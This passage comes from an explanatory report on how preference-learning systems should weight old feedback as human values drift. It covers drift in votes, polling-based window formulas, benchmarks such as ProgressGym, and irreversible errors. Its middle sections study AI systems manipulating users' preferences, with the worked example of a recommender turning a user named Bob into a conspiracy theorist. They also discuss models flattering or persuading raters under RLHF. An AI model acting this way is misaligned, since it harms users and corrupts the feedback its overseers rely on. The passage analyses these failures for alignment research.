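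The ranking of the models did not drift in the same way. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend. This can happen if visitors reject both answers when the better one falls below some standard, but otherwise choose between them by their difference in quality. Raising the standard then increases "both are bad" votes without changing how visitors choose between the answers.

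Thumbs-up ratings depend on the standard, so when it rises, an old thumbs-up is worth less than a new one. DPO uses only the difference between two rewards, and a rising standard cancels out of that difference, so discounting old comparisons for that reason would discard good data. A flat average across model pairs doesn't rule out shifts in taste, for example towards shorter answers, but it shows that feedback can drift a great deal while relative preferences remain stable.

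Old absolute ratings can also be corrected for drift and kept in use instead of being forgotten. The drift was largely shared across models, so Chen and colleagues estimated it for each month from votes on other models that had not changed. Subtracting this estimate cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### Other responses to changing preferences

Some methods prepare for a shift without tracking it. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses preferences that differ across regions, groups and cultural trends by training for good performance in the worst case within a set of plausible distributions. This approach needs no time stamps, which is useful when the direction of change is unknown. But if the data already show a clear trend, NS-DPO can follow it, while a worst-case method also guards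 against shifts that never happen.

Continual alignment updates a model repeatedly and tries to preserve what it learned before. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) summarises the approach as a loss for current preferences plus a penalty for departing from earlier aligned versions. The penalty works against discounting by giving the past a lasting influence, because some old behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, should survive when preferences change. A single γ can't preserve such behaviour selectively, since it discounts all comparisons of the same age equally. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) cites Continual Proximal Policy Optimization, which adds continual learning to RLHF, as one of two representative methods, and calls the area relatively underexplored.

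Preferences can also change with circumstances and later change back. Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, study an agent with several objectives whose relative importance depends on the context. The agent infers the current weights as it acts. If the same context returns, old data from it may be more relevant than recent data from another context, but weighting by age alone would give the old data less weight.

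A changing environment doesn't always make old data misleading. In *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, Das, Radji and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that recommends treatments to a group of farmers over many seasons. Each trial produces several measurements, such as yield and water use, and each farmer has a fixed vector of preferences over them. A farmer in a dry region might care most about water use. The learner observes these measurements rather than pairwise choices, and the reward is their sum weighted by the farmer's preferences.

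Das and colleagues assume that seasonal drift in weather and other conditions affects only how noisy the measurements are. The average effect of each treatment stays the same, so each farmer's best treatment never changes. Their algorithm, Dri-MED, accounts for differences in noise and chooses treatments at random, favouring those that may be best. Its worst-case regret is of order d√(κT), up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. If the largest variance is four times the smallest, the bound is twice what it would be if the noise were constant, however often the conditions change.

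Dri-MED must also give each farmer at least a set fraction of the average reward from a baseline policy. The expected number of violations is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with abrupt, periodic, gradual and no drift, it clearly outperformed a standard baseline. These results depend on the assumption about averages. If drought changed which treatment works best, or farmers changed their priorities, old measurements or preference weights would become misleading, and the theorem would no longer apply.

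## What the results imply for learners that track changing human values

Regret bounds measure time in rounds, but people's values change over months and years. The bounds also assume that errors are independent, that preferences change without the learner's influence, that current preferences are the right target, and that losses add up. Each assumption can fail when the learner tracks human values, and the failures affect memory length in different ways.

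### Memory length in years

Gallup's polls on same-sex marriage record a long, real drift in US opinion. They ask whether the law should recognise such marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional ones. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, or about 1.6 percentage points a year, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

Suppose a learner estimates current support from n independent yes-or-no answers a year. If support drifts by D a year and a single answer has standard deviation σ, the earlier formula for one drifting mean gives a best window, in years, of

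(2σ²/(D²n))^(1/3)

With D = 0.016 and σ = 0.5, the window lasts 1.25 years for a service that collects 1,000 answers a year and about six weeks for one that collects a million. The larger service has less drift per answer, so its window covers more answers (125,000 instead of 1,250) but much less time.

The formula doesn't depend on the direction of drift and is not very sensitive to its speed. By May 2026, support had fallen to 65%, a decline of about two points a year since 2023. At that speed, the best window for 1,000 answers a year is 13 months instead of 15. A learner that extrapolated the old trend from 71% in 2023 would do much worse, predicting about 76% for 2026, 11 points too high.

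The national average also hides differences between groups. Support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. With 1,000 answers a year from each group, the best window for Republicans is about seven or eight months, but these figures give no reason to discard any of the Democrats' answers since 2022. A single memory length would be too long for Republicans or too short for Democrats.

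### Errors that many people share

The six-week window depends on the errors in a million answers being independent. Errors in real feedback are less independent, because a news story or a new rating screen can push many answers in the same direction.

To include this in the calculation, suppose all answers in a month share an error with standard deviation u, drawn afresh each month. The variance of an average over w years is then (σ²/n + u²/12)/w, and the best window becomes

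(2(σ²/n + u²/12)/D²)^(1/3)

More answers reduce the first term in the inner bracket but not the second. The table assumes a shared error of two percentage points. Typical error combines noise and lag and is given in percentage points.

| Answers per year | Best window, independent errors | Typical error | Best window, shared monthly errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 months | 1.7 | 16 months | 1.8 |
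| 100,000 | 3 months | 0.4 | 8 months | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 weeks | 0.2 | 8 months | 0.9 |

When errors are shared, going from 100,000 answers to a million barely improves accuracy. A learner that kept the six-week window would have a typical error of about 1.6 points, nearly ten times the value given by the formula for independent errors. Short-lived shared errors are therefore a reason to use a longer memory, and the difference they make is largest for the services with the most data.

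A longer memory can't remove a persistent error. In July 2026, Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%* reported a poll in which 54% of respondents were in favour, 32% were opposed and 13% were not sure. In May, Gallup (2026) had found 65% in favour, 32% opposed and 3% with no opinion. Among people who took a side, support was 63% in the July poll and 67% in Gallup's, so the undecided account for much of the gap. A learner that switched from Gallup's question to the other poll's would record a fall of 11 points, equal to about seven years of drift at the earlier pace. The article's headline makes a similar comparison by setting 54% against the 71% peak.

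Other polls agree more closely. PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* reports 67% support in 2024, two points below Gallup's figure for that year. But surveying millions more people in either poll would not show which figure is closer to the truth.

A change in who gives feedback can also look like a change in values. In Gallup's May 2026 data, support is 78% among people aged 18 to 34 and 52% among those aged 55 or over. If an assistant's raters become younger, their average opinion moves even if nobody has changed their mind, and a learner with a short memory follows that shift quickly. Reweighting the answers by age corrects this by changing what the learner estimates, but not the length of its memory.

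### Preferences that respond to the learner

The bounds of Garivier and Moulines and of Besbes and colleagues assume that rewards change regardless of what the learner does, but an assistant that talks to people every day can change what they want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action brings a reward and affects the next situation. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has situations s, actions a and a "cognitive state" θ for the person, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. After an action, the next situation and the next cognitive state follow the probabilities

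P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change the standard by which the person judges later actions. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user named Bob. Bob objects at first, so the first showing earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. Over ten rounds, showing the content every round earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If doing nothing earns 0, a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, with each round judged by his views at the time, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two rounds.

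Dynamic regret barely reflects the problem. If the comparison takes Bob's views in each round as given, constantly showing him the content has a regret of 100 in the first round and none afterwards, however long the horizon. Never showing it has zero regret. Both policies have very low regret, even though they leave Bob with opposite views.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) had already criticised this kind of comparison in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Ordinary regret compares the learner's results with how another action would have done in the circumstances that the learner's own actions produced. A learner could therefore lower its regret by making every alternative equally bad. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's results with what would have happened if it had followed another sequence of actions from the start. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret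 in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) adopts the same principle for games against adaptive opponents.

Policy regret corrects the benchmark that a learner is compared with, but it does not correct the objective. If the reward is Bob's satisfaction in each round, a learner that never shows him conspiracy content has a policy regret of 100(T − 2), because constant exposure would have satisfied him more. When the reward counts manipulated approval, a better benchmark therefore strengthens the case for manipulation.

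If people's reactions wear off, today's loss may depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. For this case, Arora and colleagues divide the horizon into blocks longer than m, repeat one action throughout each block and give the learning algorithm only the block's average loss. An algorithm with ordinary static regret of order √T then has policy regret of order T^(2/3), measured against the best fixed action. At a million rounds, blocks of about 100 rounds achieve this, ignoring constants and treating m as fixed. Temporary reactions are therefore a reason to use longer trials and a memory that covers them, because shorter trials mix people's reaction to the last option with their opinion of the present one.

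How well a learner can do also depends on the user's own memory. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023), a recommender shows a menu of k items each round and the user picks one, with probabilities that depend on their discounted past choices. Here γ describes how quickly the user forgets, and the recommender knows it. If the user's memory grows with the horizon and preferences respond smoothly to past choices, regret per round can shrink to zero against a restricted benchmark, which includes only mixes of choices that the recommender could produce whatever the user has chosen before. If the user's memory has a fixed length, competing even with this benchmark can take impractically long when there are many items.

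Agarwal and Brown's algorithm can compete with nearly every mix of choices if liking grows roughly in proportion to familiarity. They prove that without such structure, even finding the best mix that sustains itself is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Their earlier *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022) shows that a recommender cannot optimise over strategies that may lead users down "rabbit holes", but can do so over sufficiently varied recommendations. In both papers, the reward goes to the recommender and could be advertising revenue, so low regret is not evidence that users are better off.

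Influence on users also undermines attempts to learn the memory length from data. Bandit-over-bandit can discard its ratings at the start of each block, but changes in users' preferences carry over, so it may favour a window because an earlier window changed what users like.

Low measured drift doesn't justify a long memory either, because the learner may be partly responsible for it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn from the reinforced beliefs. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new GPT versions came out, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other effects of the same releases. If such a loop slows the drift of opinion, the window formula gives a longer memory, which increases the influence of older opinions further.

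Carroll and colleagues also examine how far ahead a system plans, which is separate from how much past data it uses. Planning only one step ahead would prevent the manipulation of Bob, because the first showing is unpleasant. But it would encourage clickbait, which pleases users at once and erodes their trust later. With a long enough horizon, a system learns to avoid clickbait but may also learn slower forms of influence.

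They then compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are in each round | Rewards moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
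| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person in each round, but the system may not alter how preferences evolve | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person in the current round, with no planning ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
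| Privileged reward | One set of preferences designated as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person who could arise | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD allows only policies that every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. It selects one of these such that no other allowed policy is better for some versions of the person and worse for none. In Bob's case, the only allowed policy is inaction.

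The examples are small and artificial, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it usually does. They still show that no memory length solves the problem of influence, because Bob's latest ratings exactly reflect what he now wants.

### Which preferences should count

Real-time reward is the closest equivalent of dynamic regret, since both measure each round against the preferences held in that round. The argument for this standard is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems trained on clicks apply it implicitly. For public policy, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that AI capabilities, public attitudes and laws all change, so keeping systems aligned may require periodically asking affected people again, for example through votes. Under this standard, a learner forgets old data to estimate current preferences, and the window calculations apply.

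Earlier preferences still deserve weight when people make commitments. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. A learner with a short memory would obey the second request, although Alice made the first one to prevent that. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that people have preferences at several levels and time scales, so a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

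Supporters of initial preferences also hope to remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues connect this standard with work by Everitt and colleagues from 2021 and list Derek Parfit's 1984 philosophical work as similar. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves only his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he hated it. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, a system that followed this standard would keep him one.

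The case for later preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some participants in the kidney study may not have had settled preferences yet. For these participants, they propose collecting more judgements and aligning the system with the preferences that eventually form. Standard RLHF resembles the final-reward objective because people rate an answer after reading it. Only the rater's final opinion counts, so a model can do well by persuading or flattering the rater.

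Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is based instead on reflective preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Carroll and colleagues classify it as a privileged reward. A learner using it could discount answers given in haste or under manipulation, even recent ones, and keep a careful answer from years ago. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so someone has to decide which kinds of reflection count.

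These standards require different treatments of old data. A learner that targets initial preferences has to keep the oldest answers and ignore later ones. One that targets reflective preferences has to weight each answer by how carefully the person considered it, and one that targets later preferences has to forecast them. As with Condorcet and Borda winners, the designer has to choose the target before choosing the memory length.

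A compromise between a person's past and present views could use the same exponential weights as NS-DPO, but γ would then express how much the person's earlier self matters. That judgement should not change just because the company has more users. When γ is used as a statistical tool, however, it should fall as feedback becomes more plentiful, if time is measured in years. Tuning γ for predictive accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much weight the earlier self should get.

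### ProgressGym: following values through nine centuries

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test learners that follow, predict or influence changing values. They collected 38 gigabytes of historical text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to fine-tune Llama 3 models that stand in for the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st. Each century has two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Qiu and colleagues describe each model's values as a vector of 19 numbers, calculated from its answers to moral questions. They compare two models by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

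The benchmark has three tasks. In PG-Follow, a learner receives preferences from each century in turn and should match the current century. PG-Predict gives extra credit for resembling later centuries. PG-Coevolve also lets the learner and the human stand-in influence each other, by fine-tuning the stand-in on the next century's answers and then on the learner's. It scores the resulting stand-in by how closely it resembles later centuries. A perfect score is 8 in the first task and 45 in each of the other two.

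The simplest method, "lifelong" alignment, trains on the current century's preferences with RLHF or DPO. The iterative version continues from the previous century's trained model, while the independent version restarts from the initial model each time. "Extrapolative" alignment instead trains on a forecast. To forecast two centuries ahead, the second-order method multiplies the latest preference label by 3 and subtracts twice the previous one. The older label therefore gets a negative weight, whereas discounting would give it a small positive one. If a label has just changed from −1 to +1, the forecast is 5, but if it stayed at +1, the forecast is 1.

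| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Second-order, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Second-order, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

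With DPO, restarting and carrying the model over gave almost the same scores, and forecasting didn't help even in the prediction task. With RLHF, the scores varied widely, partly because repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, which counted as a score of zero. In PG-Coevolve, second-order forecasting with DPO scored 39.0, compared with 36.7 for lifelong DPO and 38.6 for lifelong RLHF. Both forecasting methods failed to complete this task with RLHF.

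The first-order results are a reason for caution. According to the paper's formula, a first-order forecast one century ahead repeats the latest preferences, so it should behave like lifelong alignment. It nearly does with DPO, but with RLHF the iterative scores in PG-Follow are 0.58 and 3.58, which suggests that unstable training explains more of the variation than the forecasting method does.

Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that the texts lack cultural diversity. Models from all nine centuries are very similar on some dimensions, so a learner could score well without following much change. The benchmark provides little evidence about the best memory length because it has only nine time steps and tests no discount factors.

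Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve use later values as the standard and reward closeness to them. On the Gallup series, such a score would favour a forecast of rising support made in 1996 and a forecast of falling support made in 2023. The score measures how well a learner anticipates later values, which is the same as moral improvement only if those values are better.

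### Unequal and irreversible errors

A loss of 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds adds as much to regret as a loss of 1 in a single round. Keswani and colleagues contrast a film recommender that is slow to adapt to new tastes with a system that keeps allocating medical resources by a rule its users have since replaced with a fairer one. The medical system would do more harm even if the delay were the same in both cases.

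The best window length depends on how much error from lag matters relative to error from noise. In the calendar example with 1,000 answers a year, if the squared error from lag matters ten times as much as the variance, the best window shrinks from 15 months to seven. If the variance matters ten times as much, for instance because each false alarm changes a rule that people rely on, the window grows to 32 months. A tenfold difference in importance changes the window by a factor of only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2.

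Discarding old data does not reverse the effects of an irreversible mistake. Arora and colleagues construct a case in which the first action determines all later losses. Suppose a learner picks one of three options at random, and one of them causes a loss of 1 in every later round, regardless of later choices. The learner's expected loss over a million rounds is about 333,000, while a learner that always played a safe option would lose nothing. Ordinary regret is still zero, because after the first round every action gives the same loss. Such cases require both an objective that counts lasting consequences and limits on what the learner may try.

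Exploration is risky for the same reason. If the assistant tries an offensive answer again to check whether users still object, any harm from the test falls on them. In Zhang's noiseless example with three arms and a million rounds, suppose each test of a rejected arm does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong choice. The testing rate that balances the harm from testing against the loss from waiting then falls by a factor of ten. The average wait to discover an improvement rises from 1,400 rounds to 14,000, and the combined loss is ten times as large.

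This is a reason to avoid short windows, which force frequent exploration even when nothing changes. Dri-MED guarantees each farmer a minimum expected reward, which offers partial protection but would not rule out a rare catastrophe. ParetoUD would forbid any policy that some reachable version of the user considers worse than inaction. That protects people from harmful experiments, but it can prevent the learner from discovering that they now accept something they used to reject.

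Asking people about an action is often safer than taking it. The kidney study collected thousands of judgements without allocating a kidney, and a developer can likewise show raters a questionable answer without sending it to users. A learner that can ask without acting can check frequently for changes in values, so a shorter memory need not mean more harmful exploration. But Keswani and colleagues caution that their participants were laypeople judging hypothetical patients, and that medical professionals might decide differently.
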